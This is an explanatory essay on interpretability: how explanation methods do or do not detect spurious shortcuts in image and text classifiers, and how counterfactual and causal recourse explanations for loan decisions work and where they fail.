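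The researchers also found patterns that an external test would miss. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam even at new hospitals, and patients' positions differed in similar ways in both datasets. Some of the performance that remained when the networks were tested in Spain may therefore have been spurious. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease. That is plausible, but they measured only the half that was lost and did not estimate how much of the other half depended on position or sex.

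DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the team worked, that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, perhaps only for research. In the Physics World interview, he and his colleague Joseph Janizek recommended that every hospital in a study contribute images from patients with the disease and from patients without it. Janizek said better data had helped far more than better network designs.

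A casual viewer cannot see some of the differences between image collections. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detector networks that look for one type of difference at a time. The networks could tell positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection, by sharpness and by contrast. They found no such differences in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers software that checks images before training, but still lists patient positioning and text annotations among the causes of problems.

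### Planting patterns to test the explanations

DeGrave and colleagues already suspected the data when they looked at their heatmaps. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations would reveal a problem to someone who doesn't suspect one. The imagined user is an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag.

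To find out, they trained networks with known faults on three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. In each task they added a small text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand images, for example, the tag "MGH" marked children who had not reached puberty.

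They then checked that each network had really learned the pattern. Their spurious score is the probability that adding the pattern changes the output to the class that had it in training, for images without the pattern that the network had put in some other class:

score = P(f(x with pattern) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j),

where f(x) is the predicted class and j is the class with the pattern. For example, if the network puts 1,000 untagged hands in other age groups and moves 900 of them to "pre-puberty" when they receive the tag, it scores 0.90. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as spurious. A normal network had to score below 0.1 for all three patterns and every class.

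Three measures compare the explanations of the two kinds of network:

- *Known signal.* The researchers explain a spurious network's output for images that contain the pattern and compare the result with an ideal explanation that highlights only the pattern. High similarity is good.
- *Cause for concern.* They compare the spurious network's explanations with the normal network's on images without the pattern. This is the situation of someone who doesn't know what to look for. High similarity is bad, because nothing would alert her.
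- *False alarm.* They compare the two networks on images that contain the pattern. A variant compares the normal network's explanation with the ideal one for a spurious network. High similarity is bad here too, because it suggests a fault that the normal network does not have.

For heatmaps, similarity means structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

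They tested the plain gradient and three other attribution methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients is Expected Gradients with a single baseline, here a black image. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network and keeps only positive signals. The table shows how closely each method's heatmaps resembled one that highlights only the planted pattern.

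| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag | Hands, network relies on blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

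All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the network ignored it. With the dogs, the gradient's heatmaps matched the tag slightly better for the network that ignored it than for the one that relied on it. A highlighted tag therefore doesn't show that the network uses it, which is a good reason to swap the markers, as DeGrave and colleagues did. None of the methods found the blur.

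The result for unknown patterns is harder to interpret. On hand images without the tag, three of the methods gave the spurious and normal networks heatmaps with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own standard, so the heatmaps did differ. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the heatmaps give no warning. The similarity measure alone does not prove this, but they may be right, because an engineer who has only the faulty network has no normal one to compare it with.

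### Concepts and influential training images

The second type of explanation was TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". It measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as the wrist or a hospital tag. The user collects images that contain the concept, in this study 325 for each one, and other images that do not. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by the network's internal responses to them. The direction that separates them, v, stands for the concept. The sensitivity of class k is

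∇h_k · v,

where ∇h_k describes how the score for class k changes with the internal responses. If the product is positive, more of the concept means a higher score. Adebayo and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times for each concept to rule out chance results.

When the researchers tested for each mark, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It caused fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, a statistical test could not distinguish the spurious networks from the normal ones. TCAV won't reveal a hospital tag to a user who doesn't think to collect pictures of hospital tags.

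Training-point ranking, the third type, lists the training images that had the most influence on a prediction. A mathematical shortcut called an influence function estimates how the error on an image x would change if training had given slightly more weight to a training image z:

influence = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The two gradients, written ∇L, describe how the error on each image changes with the network's internal numbers, and the matrix H describes how the total training error curves around its minimum. The estimate can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the researchers computed it for a linear model trained to imitate the network.

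For an image with a tag, a spurious network's most influential training images tended to have tags too. But the engineer would have to choose a tagged image and notice what the influential images had in common. She would also be misled by a standard quality check, which counts how many of the most influential images belong to the right class. That number rose for the spurious networks because the tag was correlated with the class.

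### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then showed the explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only a randomly chosen group that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

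| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Spurious, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV results rejected the spurious classifier. The researchers' conclusion that none of the methods works for people who don't know what to look for is slightly too harsh. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or TCAV results rated the spurious classifier a point below the normal one, while people without explanations rated both the same. But the lower rating was a 3, the middle of the scale, and an undecided engineer may well let a faulty model through. Training-point ranking seems only to have made people more sceptical of both classifiers.

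The medians are coarse, and some look like noise. For example, the spurious classifier did better than the normal one among people who received the warning but no explanation. The participants were judging dogs. Radiologists looking at X-rays might notice more, or might be so used to hospital tags that they ignore them.

The experiment also leaves out methods that compare many explanations at once, such as SpRAy. An engineer with access to the training images could have used SpRAy to look for the planted tag, but it would probably have worked poorly for the blur, because the heatmaps for the blur were poor.

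### A reply: the information may be there

Later in 2022, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that some explanations do contain evidence of unknown spurious patterns. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether it came from a spurious network or a normal one. The classifier's accuracy is the explanation method's score, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

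Their images were computer-drawn shapes, and their planted patterns were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. For each pattern, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60.

On one set of shapes, heatmaps scored 0.72 to 0.83, influential training images scored 0.80 to 0.89, and a method that extracts concepts scored 0.71 to 0.74. On the other set, heatmaps scored 0.99 to 1.00. They scored almost as high on images that had no planted pattern and belonged to an unaffected class, where a person sees nothing unusual.

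Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the earlier measures. On one of their tasks, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, close to the 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. Structural similarity evidently varies so much with the type of image that a fixed scale from "weak" to "high" can mislead. Their own score has a clear zero point and can be compared across types of explanation.

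The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether an explanation looks different and whether a person acts on it. Cardozo and colleagues asked whether it contains any trace of the fault that a trained detector could use. The second result does not help the engineer much yet, because each detector had learned from 140 networks, half of them with the pattern it was looking for. The pattern was unknown only in the sense that some of the images did not show it. A detector that learned from squares and then recognised stripes would be more useful to her. The near-perfect scores on unaffected images also raise the possibility that the detector picked up a general side effect of training on altered images, which might not occur with natural spurious patterns.

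### Searching for patterns automatically

Newer methods generate many candidate patterns and test each one on the model, so the user does not have to guess the right one. For images, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) starts from a public dictionary of 6,144 visual components found in a foundation model's internal representation. The method changes one component of a picture at a time, turns the result back into an image and checks whether the classifier's output changes. Unlike CycleGAN, it aims to keep different changes separate and tests each one on the classifier being explained. It is up to 2,000 times faster than leading methods that search for each image step by step.

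In a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars, the system ranked graffiti and railway tracks among the components that most often reversed the decision. Other researchers had already reported graffiti, but the tracks were new. The generated images also showed that the dictionary's label "tracks" was too broad, because the component was a central view along a receding track and rails elsewhere in the picture did not count. Retraining with these images raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the errors. A person still had to decide that the tracks were spurious, and the system cannot find a pattern that is missing from the dictionary.

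For text, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use a language model to propose the candidates. Their main test case is a task in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They chose two older classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, because earlier research had established some of the spurious patterns that each one uses. UNMASK works as follows:

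1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns "true" or "false" for any example.
2. The system checks and repairs the code and merges duplicates.
3. It runs the code on 5,000 examples and keeps patterns that go with a particular label more often than chance would explain. The association must hold again in a separate part of the data.
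4. It looks at examples that have the pattern but a different correct label. If the classifier relies on the pattern, it should wrongly choose the associated label unusually often.
5. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
6. If the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant, the pattern counts as confirmed.

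The language model proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after the second step. The ten best after the third step included the patterns researchers already knew. For example, the two sentences share many words when the second follows from the first, and the second often contains "not" or "never" when it contradicts the first. The edits confirmed nine of the ten for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same result in three training runs. Removing the overlap of more than two words lowered BERT's probability for "follows" by 15.0 points, and removing negations lowered its probability for "contradicts" by 7.9 points. Three patterns that affected BERT had almost no effect on RoBERTa, a difference that statistics about the data could not have revealed because both models had learned from the same data.

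The only pattern that failed for both classifiers, a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second, had the strongest statistical association. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model may not use an association even when it is strong in the data. That is true in general, but this is a weak example. The average drop was 7.4 points, about the same as for negations, so the pattern must have failed on statistical significance. It occurred in only 1% of contradictions, which may have been too few examples.

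Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the method to film reviews, where it should find nothing, because words like "terrible" predict a negative review by expressing the opinion that the classifier has to recognise. The edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns that the researchers could test. The classifier may still use such words. An edit that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative has to express the same opinion in another way, and the classifier evidently recognised the replacement as negative.

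The results for online comments are harder to interpret. The edits confirmed all ten patterns for both toxic-comment classifiers. Six involved the names of religious, racial or other groups, which a comment can mention without being toxic. But the largest effect, a drop of 66.8 points for BERT, came from removing insults like "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic, so it is odd to call this pattern spurious. Removing them may also make a comment non-toxic, in which case the classifier was right to change its output. In an audit of 100 edits, 94 had kept the correct label, but an edit can still change other things about a text, and the system often removed several patterns at once.

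The confirmed patterns still helped correct the models, because the code could supply the group labels that deep feature reweighting needs. BERT's accuracy on the worst group of comments rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that earlier researchers got with hand-made labels. On a test of sentence pairs in which shared words are a poor guide, the best of several correction methods raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 percentage points, to 65.0%.

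UNMASK can find only patterns that can be expressed in a line of code, such as word lists, sentence lengths and counts of shared words. It therefore usually misses a writer's tone or the topic of a text, which are the closest textual equivalents of the blurred background that the image methods also missed.

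## A refused loan and the smallest change that would reverse it

Swapping the marker on an X-ray or removing a word from a comment shows what a classifier relies on. A refused loan applicant can use the same kind of test to look for a change, preferably one he can make, that would have turned the refusal into an approval.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling a refused applicant only what change would have reversed the decision. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused him a loan because he earned £30,000, and that it would have offered him the loan if he had earned £45,000. This kind of counterfactual explanation leaves all the other features as they are and ideally changes the values as little as possible. The applicant doesn't need to know the model's internal numbers.

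An invented bank can serve as a test case. It computes

score = 0.04 × income + 0.3 × years employed − 0.05 × debt − 1.5,

with income and debt in thousands of euros, and approves every application that scores 0 or above. An applicant earns 30, owes 16 and has been in his job for 1 year. That gives 1.2 + 0.3 − 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.8, and the bank refuses him.

He could have made up the missing 0.8 with an income of 50, with no debt, or with about 3.7 years in his job. To say which change is smallest, the bank has to compare euros with years.

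### Measuring the distance

Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's typical spread among the people in the data, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k.

Here x is the original application, x′ is the changed one, and k runs over the features. The MAD, or median absolute deviation, of a feature is the median distance between people's values and the feature's median. If five customers have been in their jobs for 1, 3, 5, 9 and 20 years, the median is 5, the distances are 4, 2, 0, 4 and 15, and the MAD is 4. The 20-year value has little effect on the MAD, but it would inflate a standard deviation.

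Suppose the spreads are 10 for income, 8 for debt and 4 for years employed.

| Change | Size | Spread | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 30 to 50 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Debt from 16 to 0 | 16 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Years employed from 1 to 3.7 | 2.7 | 4 | 0.7 |

The smallest change that would reverse the refusal is 2.7 more years of employment, and no combination of changes is smaller. Changing employment by one spread adds 1.2 to the score, while changing income or debt by one spread adds only 0.4. Unfortunately, the applicant would have to work for another 2.7 years to make this change.

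With three features and a simple formula, one can find the answer by hand. For a neural network, a computer has to search for the changed input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the model's score for x′ and y′ is the score the applicant needs. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises moving far from the original. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the search raises it until the score is close enough to the target. In the loan example, λ = 1 gives a cheap compromise of 2.3 years employed, which still scores −0.42. Raising λ to 10 gives 3.5 years and −0.04, and raising it to 100 gives 3.65 years and −0.004. On a complicated model the search can get stuck at a solution that is merely better than its neighbours, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

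The choice of distance greatly affects the answer. If the bank squared the scaled differences instead of taking their absolute values, the nearest change would alter every feature slightly, giving an income of 31.8, a debt of 14.5 and 3.2 years employed. Absolute differences tend to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation shorter.

Wachter and colleagues showed the effect on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their entrance test score. They asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average result. The table shows the answers for two students.

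| Distance | White student, grade average 3.7, test 48.0 | Black student, grade average 3.3, test 28.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, not scaled | grade average −1.6, test 45.9 | grade average 5.3, test 28.9, white |
| Squared, scaled | grade average 3.5, test 33.1 | grade average 3.4, test 33.4, white |
| Absolute, scaled by MAD | test 32.4 | test 33.5, white |

Without scaling, the search tended to change the grade average, because grades cover a much smaller range of numbers than test scores. For one student, it produced a negative grade average.

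The table also shows that the network's prediction depended on race, since the counterfactuals for the Black student include being white. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the output. The white student's counterfactuals don't include race, although they come from the same network.

An input close to the original also isn't necessarily realistic. For photographs, the nearest input that the model labels differently usually differs from the original by pixel changes too faint to see. Researchers call these changes adversarial perturbations and use them to fool classifiers. Many later methods therefore require the changed input to be plausible, for example by resembling real cases in the data.

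### What lowered the score

A feature attribution answers a different question about the same refusal. Suppose its baseline is the average applicant, who earns 40, owes 10 and has been employed for 5 years. That person scores 1.1, and the refused applicant scores 1.9 less. Because the formula only adds up its terms, this difference is the sum of −0.4 for income, −0.3 for debt and −1.2 for years employed.

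These numbers show what lowered the applicant's score, but not what to do about it. Raising his income to the average would add 0.4 to his score, half of what he needs. Matching the average for years employed would add 1.2, which is 1.5 times what he needs. The attribution doesn't use the cut-off, so it would be the same if the bank approved everyone above −1.

American lenders have long given explanations that resemble attributions. Credit law requires them to send rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, in practice no more than four. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes two ways the official guidance suggests to find those reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only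 just passed. It is unclear how many lenders use either method.

The choice between the two can change the reasons. Suppose the invented bank's barely approved customers on average earn 35, owe 10 and have been employed for 3 years. Compared with them, the applicant loses 0.2 for income, 0.3 for debt and 0.6 for years employed, so debt replaces income as the second reason.

Barocas and colleagues see a case for both kinds of explanation. A counterfactual helps an applicant get a different decision next time, while principal reasons show what counted against him. If a bank reports only the changes that are easiest to make, it may hide that the decision depended mostly on something the applicant can't change. The invented bank could omit years employed because the applicant can't increase them any faster, and advise him to clear his debts. He would not learn that his short time in the job had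 lost him more points than his income and debt together.

### Changes that a person can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, defined recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features that are under his control. Their method looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies two conditions:

minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x).

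The set A(x) contains the actions open to this person. Someone can't change his age, can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and must hold a whole number of credit cards. The method covers linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the invented bank does. For these, integer programming, a standard technique, finds the smallest permitted change that would reverse the decision or proves that there is none. If a method only searches and finds nothing, the person may still have recourse.

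Some people have no recourse. If the invented applicant earned 20 instead of 30 and could change only his debt, he would still be refused, because even with no debt his score would be −0.4. Ustun and colleagues show that even a classifier with the best possible accuracy can leave people without recourse. This happens, for instance, if it approves only people who meet all its conditions and someone fails one they can't control.

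The same calculation can produce a list of alternative changes for one person, which Ustun and colleagues call a flipset, or it can be used to audit a whole model. In one audit, they trained several models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers and varied a setting that determines how many features a model uses. The models had nearly the same error rate, but those with fewer features left some people without recourse. Among people who had recourse, the median shift required in at least one feature rose from 20 to 39 percentiles. A shift of 39 percentiles would take a person from the middle of the population to the top 11%.

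They traced the missing recourse to one feature, which recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. A lender could replace it with one that records only recent defaults. A developer who looked only at the error rates would have no reason to make that change.

In another audit, Ustun and colleagues trained one model on 112,500 borrowers and a second on the same data without the 14,380 who were under 35, since young adults are often missing from credit data. They set both models to approve 10% of people. For young adults, the median cost of recourse, which measures how much a person would have to change to be approved, was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. This cost can also differ between men and women even when the model doesn't use sex as an input.

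These estimates of effort assume that moving one percentile is equally hard for every feature, unless an expert supplies better figures. But moving up ten percentiles in income is probably harder than moving ten percentiles in number of credit cards.

### Tracing the effects of an action

A person who changes one feature often changes others as well. The invented applicant might follow the advice to earn 50 by finding a better-paid job, but his years employed would then drop to 0. His score would be 2.0 + 0 − 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.3, and the bank would refuse him again. To qualify in the new job, he would need an income of 57.5. If he instead stayed in his current job and paid off 4 of his debt each year, he would gain 0.5 points a year and qualify after 1.6 years instead of 2.7.

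Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, build such effects into the calculation. They use a causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on others. In their main example, an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender approves if

salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000,

and people in this imaginary world save 30% of their salary. The calculation has three steps:

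1. Work out what is particular to this person. Thirty per cent of his salary is $22,500, so $2,500 of his balance comes from elsewhere.
2. Apply the action, here a raise of $10,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. His balance becomes 30% of $85,000 plus the same $2,500, which is $28,000.

The total is now exactly $225,000, and the lender approves. A method that ignored the link between salary and savings would have given him a target salary of $100,000.

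Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on German credit records. For a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months, the ordinary method recommended waiting six years. Theirs recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. Across 50 people, the ordinary recommendations required an average of 39% more effort with one kind of model and 65% more with another.

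The idea matters more than these percentages. Under the study's formula for effort, waiting one year and borrowing less takes only 42% less effort than waiting six years, and few borrowers would agree. The researchers also assumed which features affect which, then estimated the strength of the effects from the same records. Different assumptions could have changed the advice too.

A lender rarely knows the true causal model. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, reports that later work proved recourse can't be guaranteed without the full model. A method with a weaker guarantee offers recourse with high probability and needs only the graph of which features affect which, not the exact equations.

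Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causes. They argued that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to laypeople, and that counterfactuals are useful without them. One use is to check the data for mistakes. Suppose the bank had recorded 1 year of employment for someone who had been in the job for 4. The counterfactual "3.7 years" would help him find the error. Holding everything else constant is right in this case, because correcting the record doesn't change his income or debts. The counterfactual is less useful as advice about the next few years, when his income and debts may change too.

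### A better score without a better borrower

Even accurate advice on how to raise the score may not make an applicant more likely to repay. The features used to predict repayment need not cause it. Years employed may predict repayment because organised people tend both to keep their jobs and to pay their bills. If so, an applicant who stays in a job he dislikes to satisfy the bank will raise his score without becoming a safer borrower. He could also borrow 16 from his brother, pay off the debts the bank knows about and reach a score of 0 while owing as much as before.

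Some of the changes in Ustun and colleagues' flipsets are odd. One applicant's list in the German data included getting a telephone. A 28-year-old borrower's list in another dataset included making one more payment 60 to 89 days late. Presumably the model had given that feature a misleading weight because it overlaps with other records of late payment. Ustun and colleagues suggest comparing how hard it is for people to reverse a decision by changing features that affect creditworthiness, such as income, with how hard it is when they can also change features that are easy to manipulate, such as social media presence.

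Advice that improves only applicants' scores can stop working if many people follow it. The bank's next set of training data will include people who cleared their visible debts and defaulted anyway, so the retrained model will give less weight to having few debts. It may then refuse applicants who did what the bank had recommended. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) analyses this problem and advises lenders against relying on standard counterfactuals, or on causal recourse that aims only at the score. Recommendations that aim to improve the real outcome can stay valid under a much wider range of conditions. To make them, the lender has to know what causes repayment, but its records of past loans show only what predicts it.

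### What the lender has to assume

Barocas and colleagues set out four assumptions that lenders easily overlook when they give an applicant a few features to change:

- Each change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do.
- The training data provide a fair common scale for different features.
- The advice can ignore the rest of the applicant's life.
- The model stays the same, rewards every step in the recommended direction, and has only two possible outcomes.

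The new job that resets the years employed shows that changes in features do not always match the actions a person can take. The common scale is also unreliable, because it depends on who the lender's customers are. Suppose a second lender uses the same formula as the invented bank, but most of its customers are recent graduates, so the spread in years employed is 1 instead of 4. The extra 2.7 years now count as a distance of 2.7, while the changes in income and debt still count as 2.0. The two lenders would give the same man different advice, although they would make the same decision about every applicant. A better scale would measure the effort, time or money that each change requires, but these vary from person to person. One employee may be able to get a raise just by asking, while another may be unable to get one at all.

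A man who is about to change jobs for better health insurance shouldn't stay where he is just to please a lender. To give him advice that fits his circumstances, the lender would need to know about his health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox of autonomy, because the lender would have to invade his privacy to help him act freely.

Lenders also retrain their models regularly, so the advice may be out of date by the time an applicant has carried it out, which may take years. Barocas and colleagues report a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that the lender would have to approve anyone who made the recommended change, whatever the current model predicts. That would protect the applicant but oblige the lender to make loans it has since learned are bad.

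With a complex model, progress doesn't necessarily improve an applicant's chances either. The model might give higher scores to people who have spent two to four years in a job than to those who have spent five or more. An applicant who goes past the target could then be refused, and one who gets only halfway could end up worse off than before.

Loans also differ in their interest rates. A borrower who wants a cheap loan gains little from learning how to qualify for an expensive one, and may not realise that a cheap one was possible. If nobody regulates which explanation the lender gives, the lender can explain how to qualify for the rate that earns it the most.

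Giving applicants more information would reduce several of these problems, but the lender may want to keep its model secret. In the invented example, the three single changes show that €20,000 more income, €16,000 less debt and 2.7 more years of employment have the same effect, and how far the applicant is from the cut-off. A competitor who knew that the formula adds up its terms could work out the whole rule from these changes and predict the bank's decision on any applicant.

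### Many answers for one applicant

Besides the three single changes, countless combinations would reverse the refusal. With an income of 35, a debt of 10 and 2 years employed, the applicant would also score exactly 0. The distance is 1.5, more than twice that of the nearest change, but he might be able to make these changes in a year. Wachter and colleagues recommended offering several different counterfactuals, since the closest is not always the most helpful.

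*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) adds that some counterfactual explanations give sufficient reasons and others necessary ones, and that some apply to a single case while others cover the whole model. Nearly all existing methods produce only sufficient reasons for single cases. For the refused applicant, each of the three changes is sufficient to reverse the decision, and none is necessary. If he hears only about years employed, he may wrongly conclude that he has to wait.

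The same program can also give different answers to the same question. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular program called DiCE. In its simplest mode, DiCE replaces randomly chosen features with values from other people's records until the decision changes, so a second run may recommend something else.

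A lender can use this freedom to hide discrimination. In an example from the same paper, Bob refuses Alice a loan and tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. He doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man, although he claims to prefer explanations that change as few features as possible. Hinns and colleagues found in January 2026 that this kind of selective choice is hard to detect, even for an auditor with full access to the procedure that the provider claims to have used.

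### A card that states how far the advice holds

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, proposed in June 2026 that a lender should attach a plain statement of its limits to every counterfactual. Their sample card is for an applicant in an old German credit dataset, whom a decision tree has refused because he has no savings. It contains the following information:

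- He should open a savings account and put at least 100 marks in it.
- This advice remains valid as long as his savings stay above 100 marks and he doesn't open a checking account. His housing and any other loans make no difference.
- Changes in other features, such as his job or the number of people who depend on him, may lead to another refusal.
- The same advice applies to similar applicants who are younger than 26.5, have no checking account and have less than 100 marks in savings.

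The warning about the checking account is the most useful part. Without it, a man who is at the bank to open a savings account might well open a checking account too, and lose the loan because of a feature nobody had mentioned.

The guarantee behind the card is that the advice works throughout a region, not only at one point. A counterfactual x_C is stable if there are lower limits l and upper limits u around it such that

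f(x) ≥ t for every x with l < x < u,

where t is the score needed for approval and the limits apply to each feature separately. Some limits can be infinite, which is how the card can allow any amount of savings above 100 marks. A decision tree makes the region easy to find. The tree sorts applicants through a series of questions, such as whether their savings exceed 100 marks, and everyone who gives the same answers receives the same decision. The lender follows the path to the approval and collects the limits along the way.

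A second region surrounds the applicant's original data. It contains the people the model refuses now but would approve after the same change. The statement about similar applicants is based on this region.

The nearest counterfactual in the loan example fails this test because it lies exactly on the cut-off. At 3.7 years employed, the slightest fall in income would bring another refusal. The bank could instead recommend 5 years, which would give a score of 0.4, and add that the advice holds as long as the applicant's income stays above 25 and his debt below 20. He would have to wait longer, but he would know how much his income and debt could change in the meantime without another refusal.

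Günther and colleagues also proved that if a model's score can be any continuous function of the features, a counterfactual without either kind of region gives no information about how the model treats a random sample of other people. It identifies only one exact point that leads to approval. Knowing that a whole region leads to approval does narrow down how the model might treat them. The region may still be tiny, but the card would show that, and the applicant could see that the advice is of little use.

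The method is easy to apply to a single decision tree, but many lenders use models that combine hundreds of trees, which make the limits harder to compute. Günther and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings, although they cite an earlier study in which laypeople found counterfactuals with ranges easier to understand. The guarantee covers only the current model, so it may no longer hold after retraining.

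The explanation also covers only the model's decision, not whether the applicant would repay the loan. A hundred marks is about €51, and a person who moves that sum into a savings account is hardly more likely to repay.

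## Why a language model chose one word or label rather than another

A language model continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each choice it scores every token in its vocabulary, so the choice has tens of thousands of possible foils, whereas a loan refusal has only one, the approval.

Suppose a language model continues "A sketch of lights" with "doesn't", as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". One true explanation is that the sentence had a subject and needed a verb, but that is an equally good reason for choosing "don't". An explanation of why the model chose "doesn't" rather than "don't" has to mention "sketch", the singular noun that the verb must agree with. The plural "lights" is a reason for choosing "don't", which would be incorrect here.

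### Explaining the difference between two scores

Most feature attribution methods explain a single score. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted three of them to explain the difference between two scores. The easiest to follow erases one word of the input at a time. If q is a score for the full text and q₋ᵢ is the score without word i, the contrastive attribution of word i is

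[q(fact) − q₋ᵢ(fact)] − [q(foil) − q₋ᵢ(foil)].

The first bracket is the ordinary attribution, which measures how much the word raised the score of the model's choice. The second measures how much the word raised the score of the alternative. The table uses invented scores. With no words missing, "doesn't" scores 6.0 and "don't" scores 5.0.

| Erased word | New score of "doesn't" | New score of "don't" | Why "doesn't"? | Why "doesn't" rather than "don't"? |
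|---|---|---|---|---|
| lights | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| sketch | 5.0 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

"Lights" has the largest ordinary attribution because a verb can hardly follow "A sketch of". But "lights" supports "don't" even more than "doesn't", so its contrastive attribution is negative.

Erasing every word in turn is slow for long texts. A faster version estimates the effects from the gradient:

∇ᵢ[q(fact) − q(foil)] · xᵢ,

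where xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents word i in the model, and ∇ᵢ measures how the difference between the scores responds to small changes in those numbers. In both versions, the result is simply the ordinary attribution for the fact minus the ordinary attribution for the foil.

Yin and Neubig examined why GPT-2, a language model from 2019, continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking" rather than another word. The ordinary gradient method gave most weight to "from", which explains only why the next word ends in "-ing". The most important word was "dog" when they compared "barking" with "crying", and "stop" when they compared it with "walking".

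They also compared thousands of foils for each of several common words, and found that similar evidence often explained the model's choice over similar foils. For example, when GPT-2 had to choose "black" in a sentence about general relativity, the word "relativity" counted in favour of "black" over a group of other colours. Words such as "Asian" and "Chinese" formed a separate group of foils for "black". A user may therefore need to name only the kind of alternative she has in mind.

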